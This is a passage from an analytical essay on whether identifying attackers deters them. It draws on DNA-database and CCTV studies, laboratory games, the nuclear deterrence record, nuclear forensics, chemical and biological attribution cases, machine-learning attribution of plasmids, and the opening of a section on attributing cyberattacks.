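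Before the reform, about 15 percent of the men committed another crime within a year and were convicted of it. Registration reduced that figure by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent. The reduction was about 25 percent over two years and 13 percent over three. The reduction may have shrunk partly because men who were not registered at first were often registered when police charged them again, which made the two groups more alike.

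In the first year, registration reduced reoffending by 71 percent among men facing their first charge and by 30 percent among those with earlier charges. Most of the effect came from men aged 18 to 23, and Anker and colleagues found no statistically significant deterrence among older men.

The Danish study separates deterrence from detection by using the time laboratories need to process DNA, usually up to four weeks. When Danish police identify an offender, they bring charges within three weeks of the crime in about 80 percent of cases, too soon for a database match to have helped. If registered men receive fewer of these quick charges, they are probably committing fewer crimes. In the first year, convictions that began with a quick charge fell by 43 percent, while those that began with a slower charge hardly changed. If the men were committing fewer crimes of every kind, convictions from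 slower charges should have fallen too, unless police were solving a larger share of those crimes.

Anker and colleagues used this difference to estimate both effects over three years. Registration reduced the number of new crimes by about 32 percent. It also raised the share of crimes that police solved by nearly five percentage points from a base of 40 percent, a relative increase of about 12 percent. Each 1 percent increase in the chance of detection therefore went with a fall in crime of roughly 2.7 percent (32 divided by 12), a ratio economists call an elasticity. Earlier studies of police hiring had found smaller elasticities, between 0.1 and 2, but hiring 1 percent more officers probably raises the chance of detection by less than 1 percent.

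The calculation assumes that registration deters crimes that are solved quickly as much as crimes that are solved slowly. If the two effects differed by 20 percent, the elasticity would be about 2.4 or 2.9 instead, which would not change the conclusion much.

Imprisonment does not seem to explain the result, because the estimated reductions became slightly larger when Anker and colleagues allowed for the time men spent in prison. Nor does it seem that registered men kept offending but took more care not to leave DNA behind. Such care would not have reduced the number of crimes that police solved quickly by other means, or the number of crimes reported in Denmark, which fell by about 5 percent after the reform. Registration also led the younger men to spend more time in education and the older ones to work about four months more over the next four years.

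The men knew they were in the database because the police had taken their DNA. They may still have misjudged how much this raised their risk, and Anker and colleagues mention that television crime shows may have exaggerated their fears. The study measured the response to a change in risk that the men knew about. A government that improved its attribution in secret would catch more people but could not expect the same deterrence.

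Searching a DNA database also would not lead police to a bomber with no criminal record, because the bomber's DNA would not be in it. Police could still compare DNA from the bomb with that of anyone they already suspected.

### Surveillance cameras

Cameras can help police identify an offender after a crime, and they can also let someone watching intervene during it. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of research on cameras in public places. Most of its 76 studies came from Britain and the United States, and each compared changes in crime in areas with and without cameras. Crime was 13 percent lower overall in the areas with cameras, according to the College of Policing's guide for British police, *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, since updated with these results).

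The table uses figures from the review, as reported in *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023). A relative effect above 1 means crime fell in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. If the range includes 1, the cameras may have had no effect.

| Type of crime | Number of studies | Relative effect | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.22 |
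| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 | 1.01 to 1.55 |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.34 |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.32 |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.16 |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.16 |

Cameras worked best in car parks, where crime fell by 37 percent. They had no clear effect in town and city centers or on violent crime. Violent people do seem to care about being identified, though, since DNA registration in Denmark reduced convictions for violent crime by 63 percent in the first year.

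The College of Policing rates the evidence that cameras reduce crime overall as very strong. Gaffney and colleagues are less confident because results varied greatly between studies and the review did not assess each study's risk of bias. Cameras can also make crime appear to rise because the police learn of more of it.

The review found that crime fell by 15 percent where people watched the cameras live. Where the cameras only recorded, the relative effect was 1.02, with a range from 0.95 to 1.08, so there may have been no reduction. An unwatched camera can only help identify offenders after the crime, so this result suggests that identification may not be able to replace surveillance.

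However, the comparison is imperfect because nobody assigned live monitoring at random. Every British study that specified the type of monitoring covered cameras that were watched live, and cameras generally worked better in Britain than elsewhere. Live monitoring also varied in quality. In some English control rooms, operators had no direct line to the police, so when they saw a crime in progress they could only call the emergency number like anyone else.

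In Medellín, Colombia, surveillance cameras reduced crime even though they added little real risk of punishment. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Gómez, Mejía and Tobón studied a program that placed cameras almost at random. Both crimes and arrests fell, although the city had not expanded its capacity to monitor the cameras and prosecutors could not use the footage. Gómez and colleagues conclude that the cameras reduced crime by deterring offenders rather than by putting them in prison. If so, offenders were responding to a mostly imagined risk, and the effect might fade if they learned how small the real risk was.

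*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger expansion of surveillance, in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities that already had camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras, which helped separate the effect of cameras on crime from the effect of crime on the number of cameras. Crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime committed in public view. This is consistent with offenders responding to the risk of being seen, but it also suggests that street cameras would do less to deter someone preparing a weapon indoors.

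### Certainty and severity

In Becker's simplest model, doubling the chance of punishment deters an attacker exactly as much as doubling the penalty. Most researchers who study real offenders think the chance matters more. Doleac writes in a newsletter post, *cameras are good*, that decades of research support this view. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded more precisely in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the evidence that more certain punishment deters people is almost entirely about the chance of getting caught, not about what the courts do afterwards.

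Doleac suggests that part of the explanation may be offenders' impatience, which weakens the threat of a long sentence. She cites the 24/7 Sobriety program, which calls in people on probation for drug and alcohol tests and immediately jails anyone who fails, for a short time. It appears to be very effective at reducing drunk driving, although the penalties are mild.

Raising the chance of getting caught can also be cheaper than lengthening sentences. Doleac calculated that DNA databases prevent a serious crime for less than $600, compared with about $7,600 for longer sentences and at least $26,300 for hiring police. Her figure doesn't include any loss of privacy. Longer sentences also prevent crimes partly by keeping offenders locked up, so the comparison is not purely between certainty and severity. But the gap is wide, and she used a cautious estimate of how many crimes each profile prevents.

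Being easier to identify does not always make people behave better. American sex offender registries increase surveillance of people with past convictions, but the research that Doleac reviews found they did not reduce reoffending. One possible reason is that the registries are public, and the stigma makes it harder to find work or housing, which leaves people with less to lose from another conviction.

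These findings favor spending on investigators over threatening harsher punishment, except against attackers whose gain exceeds any possible penalty or who expect to die.

### Destroying money in secret

In the field studies, it is hard to tell whether people are avoiding punishment or dislike being seen to do wrong. Laboratory games give researchers more control. The economists Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced the "joy-of-destruction" game in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009). Two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. They play repeatedly and gain no money by destroying the other's.

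In one experiment, two players could destroy each other's money. In one version, each player could see what the other had done. In the other version, chance also destroyed some of the money, so a player who lost money could not be sure that the other player was responsible. Players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions when the losses could have been due to chance, but only rarely when their actions were visible.

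In a passage reproduced in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016), Abbink and Sadrieh report that open destruction soon stopped. They attribute this to fear of retaliation, which makes it a small-scale version of deterrence by punishment. The players apparently still wanted to destroy, since they did so when they could hide.

Fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann tested a simpler game. Each player made only one decision, so neither could retaliate, and destroying the other's money cost them some of their own. Players were still significantly more likely to destroy the money if chance might have destroyed it anyway. Abbink and Herrmann's explanation is that cover from chance lowers the moral cost of being nasty.

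People might be more willing to destroy the money because their choice matters less, rather than because it is easier to hide or excuse. If chance would destroy the money a third of the time anyway, a player who chooses to destroy it makes a difference only two-thirds of the time, and so does less harm on average.

The players also risked only small sums, and a person who would burn a stranger's money in a laboratory is not necessarily more likely to hurt anyone outside it. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which combines the results of many such games, notes that experiments on antisocial behavior are fewer and more varied than those on cooperation. The 40 percent figure therefore describes one game and does not measure how many people would attack if they could do so anonymously.

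### Fewer attacks or none

These studies all measure average reductions in harms that are common and limited. A 40 percent reduction, close to the first-year effect in Denmark, would lower a city's expected burglaries from 100 a year to 60, which most people would call a great success. But if each attack destroyed a city, 60 a year would be nearly as disastrous as 100.

The same 40 percent cut achieves little even when attacks are rare. If a country expects an average of one catastrophic attack every ten years, and the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 99 percent. After the cut, it is still 95 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, the country would have to prevent about 99.8 percent of the attacks.

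Even identifying every attacker might not prevent catastrophic attacks. The Danish police solved about 40 percent of crimes before the reform, so solving all of them would multiply that share by 2.5. If the elasticity of 2.7 held over that whole range, crime would fall by about 92 percent. The same reduction in catastrophic attacks would leave a 34 percent chance of at least one in 50 years. But the Danish estimate comes from a change of about five percentage points, and nobody has observed how people behave when identification is nearly certain. The response could be stronger or weaker at higher rates of identification.

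Whether a still higher risk of identification would deter more crime depends partly on who is still offending. A 40 percent reduction could mean that every offender commits 40 percent fewer crimes, or that 40 percent of offenders stop completely and the rest carry on as before. In the first case, raising the risk further might deter more crime, but in the second, the remaining offenders might ignore any risk. The differences between first-time and repeat offenders in Denmark show that people do not all respond alike, but we can't tell from them how many people would never respond.

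Deterrence would probably also be stronger against catastrophic attacks than against burglary, because a government would investigate the destruction of a city far more thoroughly and punish it much more heavily. Danish police solved only about 30 percent of property crimes, so the share solved could rise a great deal.

It would be very hard to test in the same way whether the risk of being identified deters catastrophic attacks. Doleac could detect a 17 percent reduction in reoffending because she had records of about 50,000 violent offenders, more than a quarter of whom reoffended. A country that suffered five catastrophic attacks in one half-century and three in the next could not tell whether its investigators had deterred anyone or it had just been lucky.

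## The record of nuclear, chemical and biological attacks

The evidence on catastrophic attacks must come mainly from history, which contains many threats and few attacks. The record is clearest for states with missiles. Satellites and radar can usually show where a missile came from, so a state that fired hundreds of them would reveal its identity. The harder problem for the Cold War superpowers was ensuring that enough of their own weapons would survive to retaliate.

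### How retaliation became secure

For some years the United States kept part of its nuclear bomber force in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack on the airfields would miss it. Bostrom notes that this was very costly and made accidents and unauthorized attacks more likely. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium.

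Hardened silos, which are underground concrete shafts, protect missiles from anything but a close hit. If an enemy aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, about 40 missiles survive, enough to destroy many cities. But Bostrom explains that a silo force large enough to guarantee retaliation may also be large enough to destroy the other side's silos in a first strike, which gives the other side a reason to panic in a crisis.

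Submarines helped most, because an attacker cannot destroy submarines it cannot find, however many warheads it has. Strategists widely believed that no first strike could eliminate a whole submarine fleet. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability. Until then, American war plans had leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. In 1985 the Soviet Union added road-mobile missile launchers, which were harder to hit than silos.

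These forces allowed Jervis to treat nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a strong defense, but governments were less convinced. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, used American and Soviet records to examine whether leaders accepted that each side could always devastate the other. The technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but neither government ever settled on the view that the balance would last. Both kept trying to escape it by building more weapons or changing their strategies.

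Milne also calculated that in a nuclear war between the United States and China, each could badly hurt the other, but the much larger American force might still have limited the damage to the United States under some conditions. China's arsenal has more than doubled since then. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said of the two countries that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate." Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, points out that this came close to an admission the US government has traditionally refused to make. Colby still wants the United States to build more small nuclear weapons, arguing that a president might refuse to use the large ones.

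Second-strike capability depends on facts about technology that could have been different. Bostrom describes a world, which he calls "safe first strike", where submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect. Countries there would lack a second-strike capability, especially if nuclear weapons were also so fragile that one explosion could destroy other weapons over a wide area. Whichever side attacked first would survive mostly unharmed, or might at least believe it would. The fear of being second would be reason enough to attack, even if neither side wanted anything from the other.

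Bostrom adds a variant in which new technology makes land or raw materials much more valuable, so a government might gain from a nuclear war as well as fear one. A second-strike capability might survive in that world, but the threatened punishment would have to outweigh a larger gain from attacking.

### What eighty-one years without a nuclear attack can prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in an attack since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. This rules out some very pessimistic estimates of the risk. If the chance of an attack had been 10 percent every year, the odds against 81 years without one would have been about 5,000 to 1.

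Eighty-one years without an attack do not rule out a risk that most people would find alarming. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of going that long without an attack would be 44 percent, so the record would not be surprising. Even at 3.6 percent a year, the chance would be one in twenty. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack in the next century is 63 percent.

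The record also doesn't show why nobody attacked. Fear of retaliation is one explanation, but leaders may also have had no goal worth a nuclear war, or strong moral objections to these weapons. The writer Ward Wilson argued in 2008 that the failures of nuclear deterrence are indisputable while its successes are speculative, a claim that Culp disputed in *The Nonproliferation Review*. Nuclear deterrence has certainly failed at times. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, sent troops into Russia in 2024. But all of these attackers had limited aims, and none had nuclear weapons, so while their attacks show that nuclear threats do not deter everything, they are weak evidence about whether such threats deter nuclear attack.

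According to Bostrom, historians with access to opened archives have found a disconcerting number of incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, and some scholars think the world survived only through a good deal of luck. In November 1979, a training program fed into American warning computers made a large Soviet attack appear to be under way. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Both were false alarms in the sense used by Baliga and colleagues, and a government that acted on one would have started the war it meant to deter.

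The near misses show that safeguards can work, since people caught the errors in time, and Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the alarm. But both superpowers were still prepared to consider launching within minutes of a warning, even though by 1979 both had second-strike forces that could survive an attack and so made a quick response less urgent. Deterrence seems to have removed much of the incentive for a deliberate attack but done less to prevent mistakes.

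### Attacking through terrorists

A state that wanted to avoid retaliation could give a nuclear bomb to a terrorist group and deny involvement. American officials used fear of such a transfer to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) tests whether the sponsor could expect to stay hidden.

No nuclear terrorism has occurred, so one study of attribution examined ordinary terrorism instead. It used more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008 from the Global Terrorism Database, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013). Researchers had identified the attackers in only 40 to 45 percent of all cases, according to Leah's *Article Review 25* (2013). The rate rose with the number of deaths.

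| Attacks | Share traced to a group |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 deaths, worldwide | 40 percent |
| More than 100 deaths, worldwide | 73 percent |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97 percent |

The last figure represents 36 of 37 attacks, according to Lieber and Press (2013) in *The Sham of All Fears*. They attribute this to powerful countries spending vast resources to find out who committed the worst attacks against them, and using threats and force as well as detective work. After September 11, 2001, even Iran and Pakistan helped the United States gather intelligence, partly to clear their own names.

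Lieber and Press then asked how hard it would be to identify the sponsor once the group was known. A government would give a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years and that had proved competent and able to keep a secret. Few groups have state sponsors, and those that do usually have only one. Of the states that sponsored terrorism in 2013, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

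That list has since grown. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for several bombs if enriched further. The list still has only three states, and they support mostly different groups.

Suppose a government sponsors a terrorist attack, and investigators have a 97 percent chance of identifying the group and then a 90 percent chance of connecting it to the right government. The sponsor faces an 87 percent chance of exposure. In Becker's simple model, using terrorists makes a difference only to a leader who values the attack at between 87 and 100 percent of the expected punishment. A leader who values it less would not attack at all, and one who values it more would be willing to attack openly. If the chance of identifying the group is instead the worldwide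 rate of 73 percent, the lower limit falls to 66 percent. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* describes giving terrorists a nuclear weapon as being as suicidal as a direct nuclear strike. The model supports a more modest claim but much the same policy.

### Objections to the terrorism figures

Thirty-seven attacks is a small sample, and a true attribution rate as low as 86 percent could plausibly have produced 36 successes. Some groups also claim their attacks, which makes attribution easy, whereas a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would have strong reason to keep quiet. In reply to a related question, Press pointed out that the United States had firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to Al Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

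A more serious problem is that the percentages measure how often someone was blamed, with no separate count of how often the blame was wrong at first. In March 2004, three days before an election in Spain, bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and the United Nations Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day. Evidence soon showed that the bombers were Islamist militants. A mistake that lasts a few days does little harm in a criminal investigation, but after a nuclear explosion somebody might retaliate before it is corrected. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) warns that attribution can be indefinite and controversial, especially when a state may be involved or when blame has become a domestic political dispute.

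Other critics accept the figures but doubt that a deliberate transfer is the main danger. *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argues that terrorists are more likely to steal highly enriched uranium and build a bomb themselves. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of it at the time, and fifty kilograms would be less than 0.004 percent of that. Leah raises the similar possibility that the supplier could be an individual, like the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad.

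A sponsor might also falsely claim that its bomb was stolen. One reader suggested to Press that a government with unruly security services could sacrifice a few officers and blame them for the transfer. Press thought no adviser could safely propose this to Iran's leader, since the regime's survival would then depend on its enemies' mercy. He is probably right about a leader who plans an attack. But by the same reasoning, a government whose bomb really was stolen could expect little mercy either, and threatening to punish governments whether or not they were complicit does nothing to deter the thief.

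### What nuclear forensics can establish

Most attributions in the terrorism record came from intercepted calls, informers, computer surveillance and tips from allies. Nuclear forensics, the laboratory analysis of nuclear material or explosion debris, can add physical evidence. The United States used an early form of it in 1949, when its aircraft collected radioactive debris within days of the first Soviet atomic bomb test on August 29. President Truman announced the test on September 23.

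In that case only one country was a likely source, so scientists mainly had to find out what had exploded. Tracing a bomb of unknown origin is harder. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report by physicists and other specialists convened by the American scientific societies APS and AAAS, estimates when each result would be available after a terrorist explosion.

| Question | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Was radioactive material involved? | An hour or less |
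| Was it a nuclear explosion? | An hour or less |
| Did the bomb use uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days |
| How old was the material, and how did someone produce it? | A week to months |
| What was the bomb's design? | Weeks to months |

The later results depend on small differences in composition. Uranium and plutonium each have several isotopes, versions of the same element with different masses, and their proportions depend on the reactor or enrichment plant that produced the material. Radioactive material also decays into other elements at a known rate, so the amount of those elements shows roughly when someone last purified the material. Impurities may point to a particular process or region.

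Investigators cannot identify a culprit from this evidence unless they can compare it with samples or records from the plant that made the material. Many of these are abroad or secret. Without a match, investigators may still be able to exclude some countries, which helps prevent retaliation against the wrong one. But even a perfect match shows only where the material came from, not who took it, bought it or set it off.

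APS and AAAS expected political leaders to face public demands for action during days to months of uncertainty, when early findings might still need revision. The delay matters less for deterrence than for avoiding mistakes, because a punishment that comes a few months later deters almost as well. A government that can withstand the pressure to act therefore loses little by waiting.

The physicists also considered which members of a plot would care about being traced. A terrorist group that intended to claim the attack would not, and perhaps neither would helpers who shared its beliefs. But the plot would also need people to supply material, transport and money, and people with unusual skills such as machining uranium. Some of them would be working for pay, and the risk of being identified might deter them. The main deterrent for the terrorists themselves would be the prospect of failure.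 If police seized smuggled uranium and traced it to the plant it came from, the owners could stop the leak before anyone built a bomb. Attribution would then contribute to denial without relying on the fear of punishment.

A later review, the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), found that American laboratories had become faster since 2010, partly by running steps in parallel instead of in sequence. Funding had increased only until 2016. The first Trump administration then shifted its focus from terrorism to competition with other major powers. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon's main agency in this field ended many of its research programs, and the Department of Homeland Security largely stopped coordinating the work. The committee met only a few people in the program who could explain how an operational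 system should fit together.

Lieber and Press argued that officials who publicly lament gaps in forensics encourage enemies to think they can attack anonymously, when the real strength of American attribution is everyday intelligence. But if nobody may mention a program's weaknesses, it is unlikely to get the money to fix them.

### Pledges to hold suppliers responsible

Several governments have tried to make the threat of retaliation explicit. In 2006 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned leaders who used terrorist methods against France that they would face a "firm and appropriate response", which might not be conventional. The American government went further in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised to hold "fully accountable" any state or group that supports or enables terrorist efforts to get or use nuclear devices, and said that a terrorist nuclear attack on the United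 States or its allies could qualify for "the ultimate form of retaliation". The Arms Control Association, which quotes the passage, considers the policy questionable.

A separate American strategy that year stated that deterring support for such terrorists requires the means to attribute that support quickly and accurately, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 then made it a primary objective to convince adversaries that investigators would trace any nuclear attack to those responsible.

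The pledge appears to be current policy. In March 2026 Colby told senators that the administration would not conduct a formal posture review, and he praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. In August he and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that declaratory policy would not change.

It is less clear what the pledge would mean in practice, because "enables" could cover both a government that hands over a bomb and one that pays its guards too little. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* treats authorized transfers and security breaches as separate problems, and they seem to need different threats. Threatening to punish a government for a theft gives it a reason to guard its uranium better, but also a reason to say nothing once a theft has happened, when other countries most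 need to know what is missing. APS and AAAS therefore expected the United States to cooperate with most states whose material turned up in the wrong hands, and to reserve threats for hostile ones.

Some vagueness may be deliberate. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) called the prospects for deterrence through attribution uncertain and favored an ambiguous pledge over a doctrine that relied heavily on forensics. Such a pledge doesn't oblige a president to destroy a country on weak evidence, but it may leave a supplier hoping for a mild response.

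### Four chemical and biological cases

All of this is extrapolation for nuclear terrorism. Chemical and biological incidents have actually been investigated, and that record is much less reassuring than the 97 percent figure. Two of the four cases below were deliberate attacks, one was an accident at a weapons facility, and the last may not have involved human error.

| Case | Time to attribution | Confidence | Consequence for those blamed |
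|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, 1979 | 13 years to an official admission | Now very high | None |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Nearly 7 years | Officials certain, outside scientists less so | The suspect died before trial |
| Salisbury nerve agent attack, 2018 | 8 days to a state, 6 months to two suspects | High | Expulsions and sanctions, no trial |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Unsettled after almost 7 years | Low | None based on an agreed origin |

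In Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the spring of 1979. The American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory and raised the matter publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims were living or working in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on April 2, and that farm animals had died farther along the same line. This evidence is very strong, but collecting it required interviews and records in a city that the Soviet government had closed to foreigners, and by the time it was published the Soviet Union no longer existed.

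The anthrax letters that killed five people and made 17 others ill in the autumn of 2001 bore the date of the September 11 attacks and Islamist slogans, which the sender used to look like somebody else. The FBI came to suspect an American scientist, and in August 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, a "person of interest". Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters, and the government never charged him. In 2008 it agreed to a settlement with him worth $5.8 million.

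Genetic evidence led investigators elsewhere. The spores in the letters included a few rare variants, and the FBI looked for four of them in more than 1,000 samples collected from laboratories. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to a single flask at Fort Detrick, an Army laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist in charge of the flask, killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone. But more than 100 people had access to the material, so the case against Ivins rested on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory. In 2011 a National Research Council committee judged that the science alone could not establish definitively where the spores came from.

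Britain attributed the Salisbury poisoning much faster. On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Eight days later the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. British scientists had identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union, but could not tell from the chemical where it was made. The rest of the case was based on intelligence and the likely motive. Camera footage and travel records then led police to two men, whom prosecutors charged in September and the government identified as Russian military intelligence officers. In 2025 a public inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess, a British woman killed by poison the attackers had left behind, concluded that President Putin must have authorized the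 operation. Russia denies any involvement.

Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and its allies expelled more than 100. No suspect has stood trial, because Russia does not extradite its citizens. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another Novichok agent, and Western governments again blamed Russia. Attribution succeeded in the Salisbury case, but the outcome is discouraging for deterrence. Apparently the penalty was too small, or Russian officials had expected it and thought the attack worthwhile anyway.

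Investigators have not even agreed on whether anyone is to blame for COVID-19. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Some scientists and officials think the virus passed naturally from animals to people, and others think it escaped from a laboratory. American intelligence agencies are divided, mostly with low confidence, though they agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon. The CIA came to favor the laboratory explanation in January 2025. That June, a World Health Organization advisory group found that the available evidence favored an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information the group had requested. The United States has barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years for failing to hand over records, not for causing the pandemic.

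Lieber and Press found that deadlier attacks are easier to trace, but the Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people and its origin remains unexplained. A bombing is clearly an attack, whereas an outbreak may be natural, accidental or deliberate. By the time doctors notice an outbreak, the first patients may have recovered or died, and the place where it started may have been cleaned. Whoever controls that place also controls most of the evidence. Britain controlled the scene of the Salisbury attack, had camera footage and hospital samples, and blamed Russia within days. In Sverdlovsk and Wuhan, outsiders depended on governments that had a reason to withhold information.

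A delay as long as the one in the anthrax letters case would weaken the threat of even a severe punishment, and no court convicted anyone in any of the four cases.

### Tracing engineered DNA

The DNA of an engineered organism may indicate who designed it. Laboratories tend to reuse the same pieces of DNA, arrange them in similar ways and make similar small choices when several would work equally well. Computer models can learn these patterns from sequences whose designers are known, much as scholars learn an author's style to identify anonymous writing.

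Most of the tests use plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists routinely engineer and share. Addgene, a nonprofit repository, stores them and records which laboratory deposited each one. In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Ethan Alley and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on this collection, which then held about 82,000 sequences. They tested whether it could predict which of more than 1,300 laboratories a plasmid came from, using plasmids that were not in its training data. Its top prediction was correct 70 percent of the time, and the correct laboratory was among its top ten 85 percent of the time. The corresponding figures for an earlier model, from 2018, were 48 and 70 percent.

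Accuracy then rose quickly.

| Test | Correct first guess | Correct within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network by Alley and colleagues, 2020 | 70 percent | 85 percent |
| PlasmidHawk, which compares sequences directly, 2021 | 76 percent | 85 percent |
| Winner of a public competition held in 2020 | About 82 percent | About 95 percent |

The competition used the same collection of plasmids as Alley and colleagues, so those two results are directly comparable, but PlasmidHawk's test was slightly different. In 2022 Igor Soares and colleagues, in *Improving lab-of-origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids via deep metric learning*, also placed the right laboratory in the top ten about 90 percent of the time. Their model still did so 76 percent of the time when trained on only a tenth of the sequences, which matters because many laboratories have published little for a model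 to learn from.

The delay is short, and most of it goes into getting a sample and reading its DNA, which modern machines can do in about a day. A trained model then produces its list almost at once. This would be a great improvement on the years that investigators spent on the anthrax letters, if the method worked as well on a dangerous pathogen as it does on plasmids. The published tests do not establish that, because they include no attacks.

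At 82 percent accuracy, the model ranks an innocent laboratory first in 18 cases out of 100. That error rate is much too high for punishment but low enough for deciding whom to investigate first. Narrowing more than 1,300 candidates to ten, with a 95 percent chance that the right one is among them, would save detectives a great deal of work. Alley and colleagues also adjusted their model so that its confidence scores closely matched how often it was right, so investigators could weigh its results against other evidence.

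The list also has a gap that more training cannot fill, because it includes only laboratories whose earlier work is in the collection. A designer who has never deposited anything will not be on it. Even a correct match would identify a laboratory rather than a person, as the flask at Fort Detrick did. The method also cannot work if nobody engineered the organism. The anthrax in the 2001 letters, for example, was a natural strain that laboratories had used for years.

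## The record of cyberattacks

Catastrophic attacks are too rare to show whether reliably identifying the attackers deters such attacks, but governments and companies suffer cyberattacks every day. Governments have been publicly naming culprits for more than a decade, so there is a record of what the culprits did next.

For a long time, many officials doubted that anyone could deter these attacks. William Lynn, a former American deputy secretary of defense, observed that a computer virus, unlike a missile, usually has no "return address". NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) quotes him alongside Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who warned Congress that deterrence presupposes attribution, which is often the problem in cyberspace.

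Blagden (2020) notes in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that attackers can work through other people's computers in several countries. Governments can also delegate attacks to private hackers, and *Honing Cyber Attribution* treats this as a particular obstacle to holding those governments responsible.

*The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, by Huntley and Shives, describes a 2011 article that gave five reasons why offense dominates cyberspace. One was the difficulty of attribution. The others were weak defenses, the speed of attacks, the irrelevance of distance and the large number of targets, all of which make attacks hard to stop. The list therefore mixes the denial-based definition of offense dominance with the attribution-based one. If investigators became very good at identifying hackers, the other four reasons would still apply.

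### How investigators identify hackers

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argued that attribution is a gradual reduction of uncertainty, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. Technicians find out how the intruder got in, and analysts combine their findings with other information to work out what kind of group could have run the operation. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. The conclusions at the later stages are less certain, because investigators may learn from a log file exactly how a break-in happened but not what the intruder wanted.

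Technical traces include the malicious code, the servers that controlled it and the hours the attackers worked. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky exposed a spying operation called Careto. Most of its servers were in countries where few people speak Spanish, but its programmers used computers with Spanish settings and put Spanish slang in file names. A careful attacker could fake all of these traces, so they can only support other evidence.

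Mistakes can reveal more about a person's identity. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had also used to ask for technical help. In that request, he included an email address containing his real name.

Past behavior helps identify attackers because groups often keep the same tools, servers and types of target from one operation to the next. The difficulty of an attack can also rule out suspects. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, required detailed knowledge of the plant and a set of similar centrifuges for testing. Rid and Buchanan thought that few governments, and probably no private group, could have done this.

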